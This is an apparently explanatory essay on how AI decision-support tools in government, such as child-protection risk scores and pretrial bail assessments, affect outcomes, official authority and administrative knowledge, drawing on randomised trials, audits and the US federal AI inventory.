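# AI decision support in government: case studies of its effects on outcomes, authority and administrative knowledge

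## How decision-support systems enter government work

Government agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, which tax returns an inspector opens, and whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many officials now make these decisions using a decision-support system, which is software that gives them a score, ranking, summary or recommendation but does not issue the decision. Some of these systems are statistical models trained on past cases. Others apply rules written by people, and the newest are language models that condense a long file into a page.

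Full automation removes the official from the last step. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe an old example, Dutch speeding fines, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. A roadside camera photographs the number plate, and a central agency's computers issue the fine. An official looks at the case only if the driver appeals.

In human–AI teaming, people and AI systems divide a task and exchange results as they work. This includes a city planner asking a chatbot for a draft, correcting it and asking again, but not an inspector reading a number off a screen. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) regard this back-and-forth as the transformative feature of generative AI.

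These categories are less distinct in practice. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina use a scale with four degrees of automation: preparing information, suggesting a decision, "offloading", and superseding the official. An offloading system carries out a decision unless somebody steps in, so by the definition above it is automation with a veto.

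### One claim through an agency

In a fictitious example, a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. She fills in an online form and uploads her medical letters. Software reads the letters, assigns each a category code and flags missing documents. The clerk who used to read and sort the mail now corrects the software's codes. If the form has no box for pain that comes and goes, that fact never enters the agency's data, because of a choice made by a form designer whom neither the clerk nor the worker has met.

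The next step is selection for review. A model gives the claim a risk score, the predicted chance of an event, in this case that a later check would find an overpayment. The agency sends every claim that scores 70 or more to an investigator, so 70 is the threshold, the score at which a case gets different treatment. Her claim scores 72, so it goes to an investigator, but it would not have if the threshold were 75. Team leaders used to choose files for investigation from experience, and now they manage a queue of cases already selected by score. Allocation authority, the power to choose which cases an agency looks at and who handles them, has passed from team leaders to whoever set the threshold.

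A claimant's file runs to 140 pages, and the caseworker has twenty minutes, so they start from a one-page summary written by a language model. If the summary omits a physiotherapist's note on page 96, the note will probably play no part in the decision. Another system then displays a recommendation to refuse the claim on the ground that the claimant can do seated work, along with a paragraph of reasons ready to paste. The caseworker now mostly checks the recommendation instead of forming their own view, as they did before these systems.

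The caseworker still signs the decision and may override the recommendation. In this agency, an override needs a written reason and a supervisor's initials, while agreement takes one click. Software can also enter at this stage as a dashboard that shows managers how often each caseworker overrides recommendations. Such a dashboard changes the supervisor's work at least as much as the caseworker's.

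When the claimant appeals, a system might sort the appeals or draft the agency's reply, but the tribunal's main concern is contestability, the practical ability of an affected person, court or auditor to find out how an agency reached a decision and have it changed. Contestability depends on what records the agency kept. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that under guidance from the US National Archives, AI use for "personal convenience" need not follow record-keeping rules. If the caseworker had made the summary for himself with an office chatbot and treated it as a personal convenience, the tribunal might never learn that it existed.

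This claim raises three questions about any real deployment. The first is what happened to outcomes, that is, whether the people who qualified got the benefit, how soon, and with how many errors. The second is who gained or lost authority among clerks, caseworkers, managers and designers. The third is who controls the administrative knowledge, meaning the files, data, categories, models and working experience that the agency uses to make decisions.

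### Signing a decision and determining it

The caseworker had the legal right to decide the claim, but he may not have determined the result. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

In their model a superior has the right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate investigates them and recommends one. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, which rises with the effort she puts in. The subordinate learns it with probability e. A superior who has informed herself picks the project she likes best. One who has not will approve the recommendation, since a blind choice could turn out far worse. Her expected payoff is

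E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is her gain from her favourite project, α (above 0 and at most 1) is the share of that gain she can expect when the subordinate gets his way, and g(E) is what it costs her to become informed. The subordinate's recommendation settles the matter with probability (1 − E)·e.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a caseworker can be treated as the superior and the software as the subordinate. If the caseworker has time to study the full file for only one claim in five, and the system produces a usable recommendation for nine in ten, the recommendation determines 72% of the claims he signs (0.8 × 0.9). If a smaller caseload let him study half the files, that share would fall to 45% with no change to the software. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are common in public agencies.

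In Aghion and Tirole's model, rubber-stamping can also be reasonable. As long as α is above zero, approving an unread recommendation is better than guessing, and it may be a sensible use of time for an official with too many files. How sensible depends largely on α. The analogy is slightly imperfect because the subordinate in the model has his own interests, while a risk score reflects the interests of the people who chose what it predicts. A system built to find overpayments serves only part of the duty of an official who must also pay everyone who qualifies.

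Effective authority applies the same idea to government. It means actual influence over a decision, regardless of who signs it. Some of that influence is exercised before the system makes a recommendation, by the person who designed the form and whoever chose the figure of 70.

### From frontline officials to system designers

The older literature placed effective authority with workers at the bottom of the agency. The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), his term for agencies such as schools, police forces, welfare offices and lower courts, whose workers deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion to choose among lawful decisions. Police officers decide whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. Prison guards write up inmates for "silent insolence" and decide for themselves what counts as a dirty look. Lipsky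 argued that such choices together become the agency's policy, regardless of what the legislature intended.

In Lipsky's account, frontline officials have too many cases to give each person individual attention, so they sort people into types and ration their time, at worst through favouritism and stereotyping. A fair comparison would measure a new system against that practice rather than against a caseworker with unlimited time.

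Twenty years later Bovens and Zouridis argued that in some agencies the frontline official had almost disappeared. Their main case is the Dutch system of student grants. Its officials once knew many applicants personally and had a great deal of discretion. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. In the mid-1960s the agency began using computers, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law then set detailed rules for the assessment, and the computer decided applications from forms that clerks typed in. Later the students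 entered the data themselves.

Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. They argue that discretion moves to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into decision trees and must choose what its vague terms mean. For example, the designers of the student grant system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected that reading.

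Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large "decision-making factories" that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, and left open whether it would extend to teaching, nursing or policing. The process they describe ends in full automation, whereas decision support keeps an official in place. Their closest example to decision support is the grants officer at the button, whose role was disappearing.

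Later findings are mixed. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of some 11 million yearly tax returns. Tax officials handled the remaining returns, but fraud-risk rules had selected those returns for them, so software shaped their work too. In both agencies, not even the IT experts could isolate the decision rules from the surrounding process, which had built up over many years. This complicates the theory, because it is hard to say that designers exercise discretion through rules nobody can find. The chapter also cites studies in which inspectors worked around their systems, and one in which frontline staff still made choices but the records no longer showed them.

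In a mainly conceptual paper, Goldsmith and Yang expect AI to spread discretion across the levels of an agency and also strengthen managers' oversight. They point to SALER, a system that flags possible irregularities in public purchasing in the Spanish region of Valencia. Civil servants there treat an alert as a starting point and may override it. Putri and Syahrina find that systems reduce discretion most in standardised work, such as job placement, and least in policing.

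It remains a hypothesis that decision support moves power from frontline officials to system designers. It can be tested in child protection, bail, enforcement, welfare, asylum and military command. If it is correct, changing a threshold or default should alter decisions more than changing the official does, and officials should rarely override the system. Wide differences between the decisions of officials who see the same score would count against it, as would evidence that power moved to managers rather than designers.

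### What each kind of evidence can show

A recommendation has no influence if the official would have made the same decision without it, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of influence. A better measure is the effect of access, meaning the difference in decisions or outcomes between cases where officials could see the system's output and comparable cases where they could not. Randomised trials, such as those in child protection, measure this most directly because chance alone determines which cases come with the output. But the rest of the agency stays roughly the same during a trial, so a trial cannot measure the system's effects five years later, when managers may have cut staff because they rely on it and changed its threshold.

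Without a randomised trial, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which an administrative detail such as a start date or county line happens to separate similar cases. A score threshold can also do this. If claims that score 70 go to an investigator and nearly identical claims that score 69 do not, comparing them measures how an investigation affects claimants near the threshold, but not how seeing a score affects an investigator.

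An audit compares a system, or an agency's handling of it, with a standard. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration concluded that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Such a finding establishes a gap in the controls, but not whether any business owner received a wrong decision.

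Official inquiries, such as the royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's unlawful scheme for raising welfare debts, can often compel documents and testimony. This makes them the best source on who knew what and who ignored whom, but they start from a known harm and seldom have a comparison group. Court records contain what the parties had to disclose on a legal question, which may be much narrower than the one a researcher is asking. Fieldwork, in which researchers watch and interview officials, can reveal that a caseworker rewords an entry to get the result he wants, but it rarely yields an error rate.

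The documented cases are also unrepresentative. Scandals attract inquiries, lawsuits and journalists, while trials take place where managers are confident enough to let researchers in. Systems that work tolerably or fail without attracting notice leave little to study. Reviews have the same problem. Of the 21 studies that Putri and Syahrina analysed, 13 concern welfare or public health and only one concerns courts; 19 come from the Global North. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, compares thirty cases and says they are not meant to be representative. Such evidence can show that an effect occurs, and sometimes how, but not how common it is.

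### The scale of federal use

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, publishes a yearly inventory of AI use cases in the US federal government. The 2025 edition lists 3,611, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The growth rate depends on which 2024 count is the baseline. Government Executive reports 105% growth from an early count of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%, based on the fuller total of 2,133 in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025).

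Part of the rise comes from how agencies report AI use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to reporting rules rather than new use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half of all entries, 1,818, were in operation or on trial. Many do not affect decisions about individuals. Seventeen entries from the Social Security Administration, which Brookings classes as service delivery and benefits processing, are closer to the warehouse worker's claim.

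The count is too low in other respects. It omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial products in aggregate. The undercount matters more as language models spread. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that generative AI uses across 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

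Agencies labelled 445 of the 2025 entries "high-impact", which requires them to test the system and manage its risks. Brookings found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information. The label depends on how much authority the system has in practice. Under the Biden administration, the stricter rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, whereas the Trump administration applies them when AI output is "the principal basis" for it. Of the entries that Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost their high-risk status, more than half because the agency judged that the system was not the principal basis. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category too, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path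 for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

An agency can describe almost any decision-support system as less than the principal basis for a decision, because an official signs off at the end. The warehouse worker's risk score, summary and recommendation might each be described this way, even if the caseworker looked at nothing else. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era policy, told FedScoop that a principal basis "can be really hard to tell", and that it is much easier to establish whether a system plays any part in the decision-making process.

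## Child protection: whether access to a risk score improves outcomes

Child protection is one of the few fields in which researchers have withheld a risk score from officials at random and then followed the people affected. When a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports a worry about a child to a hotline (a "referral"), agency staff decide within minutes whether to send an investigator to the home. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, put the number of such calls in the United States at four million a year, more than agencies have the staff to follow up. If staff don't investigate when a child is in danger, the child may be badly hurt or die. A needless investigation can also be traumatic, and it takes time that an investigator could have spent on another child.

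### The Allegheny tool and what it predicts

The tools in these studies originated with one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county requested proposals in 2014 and began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, with foundations paying part of the cost, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The contract went to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, co-director of the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology, according to the department's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Her group also developed the tools in the three studies below, so the evidence concerns one family of models from one group of developers.

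The first version of the Allegheny model predicted both new referrals and the child's removal from home. Later versions predict only removal. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that a high score for new referrals could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a hostile neighbour who repeatedly calls the hotline would increase the number of referrals even if the child's safety had not changed.

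Removal is also an imperfect proxy for harm, because it is a decision by the authorities and not a direct measure of what happens to a child at home. If caseworkers removed poor children more readily than others in equal danger, a model trained on those decisions will give poor children higher scores. Grimon and Mills accept that removal involves some discretion, but consider it one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. They also checked the score against hospital records that the developers did not have. Children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits that doctors associate with maltreatment, and the pattern held across racial, ethnic, sex and income groups. The score therefore carries information about harm, and not only about the agency's past decisions, but the check does not establish that children in equal danger get equal scores.

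### Accuracy and the effect of access

For an outcome such as hospital admissions for injury, the effect of access equals

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where Y(1) is a child's outcome if the staff discussing the referral can see the score, Y(0) is the same child's outcome if they cannot, and E is the average over all the children. No child has both histories, so a trial estimates the two averages from separate groups. Children whose caseworkers could have looked at the score but did not bother still count in the access group, since the same thing would happen in an ordinary deployment.

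Accuracy concerns only how well the model's predictions match later events. A common measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. The model that Grimon and Mills studied has an AUC of 0.76. This means that if we compare a random child whom the agency later removed with a random child whom it did not, the removed child has the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An accurate score can have no effect if caseworkers ignore it or already know what it summarises. It can also do harm if it shifts visits towards families whom a visit cannot help.

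In a hypothetical county, staff receive referrals for 100 children and can make 30 visits. Twenty of the children will be injured within a year if nobody visits them, and a visit prevents the injury in half of such cases. Without the score, the 30 visits reach 8 of the 20, and 16 children are injured (12 unvisited and 4 visited). With the score, staff still make 30 visits but reach 12 of the 20, and 14 children are injured (8 unvisited and 6 visited), an eighth fewer.

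Access to a risk score could also improve outcomes without shifting visits towards high-scoring children. Suppose 20 of 100 children have a high score, and staff visit 6 of them and 24 of the other 80, whether or not they can see the score. They visit 30% of each group either way, but seeing the score may change which six high-scoring children they visit. One family may have a long record with nothing new in it, while in another a violent former partner moved back in last week. A score based only on old records won't reflect the partner's return, but caseworkers may have time to find out about it if they no longer have to piece those records together.

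### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills, of Stockholm University and the University of Notre Dame, ran their trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The 4,681 observations are individual children, who appeared on 2,832 referrals. Each weekday morning, teams of about five people read out new referrals, looked up the families' records and discussed each case until they all agreed on what to do. A team member could open a screen that showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child in a random half of households, and no score for the rest. A household that was reported again kept its assignment.

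The score represents the predicted chance that the agency will remove the child within two years. That chance is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. A score of 20 marks the 5% of children at highest risk, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020). The model uses several hundred items about the household, and most of its predictive power comes from earlier contact with child protection. It excludes race, ethnicity and the new allegation. Caseworkers could already look up by hand nearly all the information it uses. Managers encouraged but did not require teams to consult the score, and teams recorded it in their notes for at least 73% of the children for whom it was available.

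Teams investigated about 30% of referrals whether or not they had access to the risk score, but the hospital records of the children in the two groups differed. The table gives the average number of visits per child without access, the change with access, and the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if access had no effect.

| Type of hospital visit | Average without access | Change with access | p-value |
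|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

The main outcome is a "harm index" that averages the six measures after putting them on a common scale. Access to the risk score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Children whom the agency removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest, a gap about nine times the effect of access.

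The 21% fall in injury admissions, which the paper's abstract emphasises, is quite uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. All six measures moved in the same direction, but they are not independent, because one visit can count towards several of them. Grimon and Mills registered the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, and the alternatives they tried gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.100. The most striking result is that the share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, from 1.5% to about 0.6%, but they had not registered that comparison either.

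For 11% of the children in the access group, the score was temporarily unavailable when teams tried to open it, and these children did no better than the control group, which is evidence that the score had a real effect. Problems with how children were assigned to the groups weaken the trial. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built the tool, also ran the lottery and made coding errors in it. Grimon and Mills had to drop 238 children whose original assignment the centre had overwritten, and another 80 moved from the control group to the access group partway through. Under the least favourable assumption about children who switched, the effect on the index shrinks to 0.041 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.101. Grimon and Mills did not develop the tool, but they describe their study as part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and her colleague Emily Putnam-Hornstein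 lead.

Hospital records are also an incomplete measure of maltreatment. Much abuse and neglect never brings a child to a hospital, and a parent who fears another report may avoid going to one. Grimon and Mills answer that the records come from outside the agency and do not depend on anyone's memory. Access to the risk score reduced total hospital visits by only about 1%, an imprecise estimate that gives no sign that families were avoiding care. They also excluded the first 30 days after a referral, because an investigation may itself send a child to a doctor in that period. The records also do not measure the distress that an investigation causes in a family where no abuse took place. On the agency's own measures, they detected no change in new referrals or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

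The evidence on inequality is weaker. In the control group, Hispanic children, girls and children in families on food stamps had worse harm scores than other children. Black children did too, but that difference was imprecisely estimated. The estimates suggest that access to the risk score cut these gaps by 55% to 82%, but chance could explain each reduction (p-values from 0.101 to 0.546). An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in a statistical routine.

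Grimon and Mills have somewhat better evidence on who gets investigated. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the score investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other children in the main regression, and access removed nearly all of that difference. But the county is poorly suited to settling the question, because 92% of its residents are white. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The specification that Grimon and Mills registered in advance does not show a statistically significant reduction in the difference.

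### Why outcomes improved although teams did not follow the score

The developers argued for these tools partly on the grounds that staff decisions did not match the scores. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) pointed out that staff had investigated many low-scoring children while leaving many high-scoring ones uninvestigated. This mismatch persisted in the Colorado trial, where teams investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see the score, but outcomes still improved.

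The new allegation explains much of this. State law requires a visit after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no record and a low score. A family with a long record may get a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect. Many high-scoring children also have a caseworker already, and 30% of those with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year. The score predicts how likely removal is, which does not show how much harm a visit would prevent and therefore how valuable it would be.

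Access to the score changed which children teams chose to investigate at a given score. Children whom teams decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards if the team had access, by 0.06 standard deviations, although this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Since the agency did not investigate these children in either group, Grimon and Mills attribute the difference to better choices about whom to investigate. Among the children whom teams did investigate, the share found to have an injury rose from 6% to 11% with access. Investigators normally did not see the score, so a high score is unlikely to have made them look harder.

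In their notes, teams with access to the score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior" that place an allegation in time. Both increases were about four percentage points. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated referrals, such as those with a question mark or the word "unclear" in the notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of assembling a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. They cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have prompted teams to consider the history.

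On this evidence, the caseworkers used the score but in practice kept authority over the decision. Wildeman (2026) likewise found in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match a score, and hotline staff in Allegheny often overrode scores that a technical fault had distorted.

### What the score alone would have done

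The law did not allow a trial in which the score decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated the result. They ranked the control group by score and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30%. Where this rule agreed with the team's real decision, they used the child's real outcome. Where the team had investigated and the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the rule. For children whom only the rule would have sent an investigator to, they calculated harm as

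max(y − R, H)

where y is the child's actual harm index, R is an assumed benefit from an investigation, and H is the lowest possible value of the index, that of a child with no relevant hospital visits. They then repeated the calculation for many values of R.

If an investigation lowers the index by less than one standard deviation, which the researchers consider realistic, teams with access to the score do better than the rule, but the difference is within the margin of error. If it lowers the index by more, the two perform about equally. These results are weaker than the abstract's statement that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation, though the assumptions favour the rule.

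Grimon and Mills also asked whether an agency should investigate every child with a score of 20. In the control group, where teams could not see the score, children with a 20 who were not investigated later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Where teams could see the score, the figure was 0.1. Mandatory investigations might therefore have helped a county whose staff never saw the score, but would add little in one whose staff did.

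The rule would also have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than teams made unaided. Critics have long objected that these tools expose poor families to more surveillance. The score depends on a household's past contact with public agencies, and poor families tend to have more of it. They may also have no way to respond to the score. The Associated Press reported that families and their lawyers in Allegheny are not allowed to know it.

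The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group, objected to Allegheny's claim that racial disparities had fallen (NCCPR, 2019). It argued that the gap had narrowed because the county was drawing in more white families, when it should have treated Black families more like white ones. The Colorado estimates suggest that the gap among low-scoring children closed mainly through fewer investigations of Black children, which is the change the group wanted. Those estimates rest on the small numbers already described.

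Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny's human services department, defends the tool on other grounds. According to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, she said that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". Her argument supports giving staff better information, but it does not address the complaint that the agency investigates too many families. A trial that holds the number of investigations constant cannot address that complaint either.

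### The Northampton County trial

A second randomised trial found that outcomes improved through a different mechanism. Northampton County, in eastern Pennsylvania, commissioned its tool from the same Auckland centre, according to The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool*. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals there over 14 months. Supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and supervisors with access to the tool received the score alongside the usual case records.

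Access to the risk score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for those at lower risk. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. Baron and two colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. None of them is a named developer of the tool.

In Colorado, access to the score changed which children got a visit among those with similar scores. In Northampton, it changed how much the agency did for children with the highest scores, so decisions there varied with the score. The difference may lie in who used it. In Colorado, a team had to agree unanimously, and the score was meant only for the meeting about whether to investigate. In Northampton, the score went to supervisors whose job was to pick out cases for more attention.

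The Northampton outcomes are also harder to interpret. A later referral requires somebody to notice a problem and report it, and Grimon and Mills regard referral counts as a noisy measure of children's welfare. In their own trial, repeat referrals from the police fell by 12.5% while those from educators rose by 7.6%, although neither change was statistically significant. Foster care also takes the child out of the household that people were reporting, which could by itself explain some of the fall in referrals, whether or not the placement was good for the child.

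The proxy problem is worse here because using the score can change the outcome it predicts. Northampton's score predicts placement outside the home, and access to it increased placements among the children with the highest predicted risk. The model would therefore look more accurate in a later check, partly because supervisors had acted on its scores. If it were retrained on records from those years, its new scores would also reflect how supervisors responded to the old ones.

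The LehighValleyNews.com article *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate* described how the county used the tool during a trial run. This arrangement may differ from the one Baron and colleagues tested. Frontline screeners did not see the score. If a screener decided against an investigation, a supervisor ran the file through the tool. If the score was between 1 and 8, the supervisor could drop the matter without reading the file, in which case the score replaced a second human review. Some members of the county council were uneasy, and the committee's chair, Lori Vargo Heffner, said it "brings up so many questions".

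### Scores in the morning only

A natural experiment in another large western county found much smaller effects. The county introduced a score in December 2021, but because of a limitation in its case-management system, screening teams could see it in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this difference to study decisions from 2020 to 2023. The data contain about 130,000 observations, each covering one child on one referral. The main regressions use either 6,845 or about 22,800 observations, partly because many records do not identify the supervisor who led the session.

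Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and had no effect on higher-risk ones, but their estimates are fragile. With all controls included, the estimated fall in the investigation rate for the lowest-risk referrals is 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so the true effect could be zero. For the second-highest risk category, the same regression implies a rise of almost 5 points, which does not fit their conclusion. They also report a shift towards a less intrusive form of investigation, but some of those estimates have the opposite sign too.

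The morning and afternoon sessions differed in more than access to the score. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although average risk was the same. If access reduces investigations, something else must have raised the morning rate. Researchers would normally subtract the gap that existed before the tool, but Haim and Vaithianathan could not separate morning from afternoon sessions in the earlier period because the timestamps were unreliable. They instead adjusted for supervisor, date and type of case, which is a weaker safeguard than random assignment.

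Haim and Vaithianathan did find that the display itself affected decisions. The screen gives each score a colour and a label, and they compared referrals just either side of each colour change. Teams were more likely to investigate, and to choose the formal track, when a score was just inside red ("very high") than when it was just inside orange ("high"), even though the underlying predictions were almost the same. Most of the other colour changes made no difference.

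The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, while teams' recorded use of the score rose. The impact evaluation from Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) also reports a larger initial effect that partly faded. The Colorado trial does not show whether its gains would last. Harm fell by similar amounts among children who entered in the first three quarters of the sample and did not fall among those in the last quarter, but this group had little time to appear in hospital records.

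Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff either absorbed what the score had taught them or learned to disregard it, and add that the model may have become less accurate. If caseworkers applied what they had learned to afternoon decisions made without the score, those decisions would improve too, and the measured effect of access would shrink even though the benefit remained. If they had learned to disregard the score, the benefit would be gone. The data do not distinguish between these two explanations.

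As a remedy, they propose that agencies consider investigating high-scoring referrals by default, unless a team gives written reasons not to. They point out that the score predicted later removals better than the teams' decisions did. But a team is deciding whether an allegation warrants a visit, and has no reason to investigate every child whom the agency might remove within two years. Vaithianathan also has a stake in the tools, although the paper reports only small effects that faded. The Colorado results are another reason for caution, because the teams that achieved gains there were free to disregard a high score when the new allegation gave them reason to.

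## Bail judges: how far a score moves decisions and whether overrides help

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge or another judicial officer decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends. Release on one's own recognizance requires only a promise to return to court. Cash bail is money the defendant must deposit before leaving jail, so people who cannot raise it usually stay there. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a consensus that courts should avoid jailing people before trial unless the risks of release are high enough. Judges usually weigh the risks that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, although some states, including New York, consider only the first.

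Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab have randomised judges' access to one risk assessment tool in several places. In Utah and in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges' decisions moved towards the tool's recommendations, but the final report on Dane County found no change in defendants' later behaviour. These results are almost the reverse of those from Colorado, where Grimon and Mills found less harm to children even though child protection teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

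### From nine inputs to a recommendation

According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), dozens of American jurisdictions now give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk-scoring tool that the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures paid to develop. Staff or software enter the defendant's age and eight facts about charges and criminal history. Race and gender are not included. A fixed formula, the same in every jurisdiction, converts the nine inputs into three scores. Two run from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and the other for the risk of a new arrest. The third is a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. A local table, officially called the "decision-making framework", then converts the scores into a recommendation on release, bail and supervision.

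The judge gets the recommendation, the scores, all nine inputs and the events in the defendant's record that the inputs are based on. This makes the PSA easier to dispute than the proprietary sentencing tool in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*.

Writing the local table that converts scores into recommendations involves a policy choice. Suppose a woman scores 4 for missing court and 3 for a new arrest. A county with staff who phone defendants before each hearing might recommend release at those scores, while a county without such staff might recommend $500 bail. Whoever writes the table decides how much risk the county should accept to keep more people out of jail, and the judge sees only the resulting recommendation. Dane County's table reflected local policies and values as well as state law and available resources, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation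 of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) examined such value choices in California, where a law known as SB 10 was meant to replace cash bail with a system based on risk assessment.

### Measuring influence in Utah

The score's influence on judges is the effect of access on their decisions. For cash bail it equals

Pr(bail | score shown, r) − Pr(bail | score withheld, r)

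where Pr is the share of cases in which the judge sets bail and r is the tool's recommendation. Researchers know r for both groups, because the software can calculate it even if the judge never sees it.

The Utah trial took place in four counties, and the analysis covers 9,855 cases. A lottery decided for each defendant whether the judge would receive the PSA. The judge worked online, without a live hearing, from the charges, the arresting officer's paragraph or two explaining the arrest, any criminal record the judge chose to look up and, in about half the cases, the PSA. The table divides each group by the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision.

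| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Tool recommended release, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Tool recommended stricter terms, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Tool recommended stricter terms, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Judges set cash bail against the tool's recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they were not shown the score and 46.1% when they were, a fall of 6.6 percentage points. This is not quite the influence defined above, because both figures are shares of all cases, not just those in which the tool recommended release. The tool recommended release for 66.0% of defendants in the group without the score and 64.1% in the group with it. Judges therefore set bail for about 80% of these defendants without the score (52.7 ÷ 66.0) and 72% with it (46.1 ÷ 64.1), so the influence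 was about 8 points towards release. Where the tool recommended stricter terms, judges set bail for about 85% of defendants without the score and 84% with it, so the score had hardly any influence.

Seeing the PSA raised the share of decisions that matched its recommendation by about 6 percentage points in both Utah and Dane County. In Utah, decisions matched in 48% of cases when judges saw the score and 42% when they did not. In Dane County, the figures were 75.5% and 69.9%, according to the 2024 preprint of a paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues. Agreement rates alone would make the PSA look far more powerful in Dane County, because judges there more often made the recommended decision even without seeing the score.

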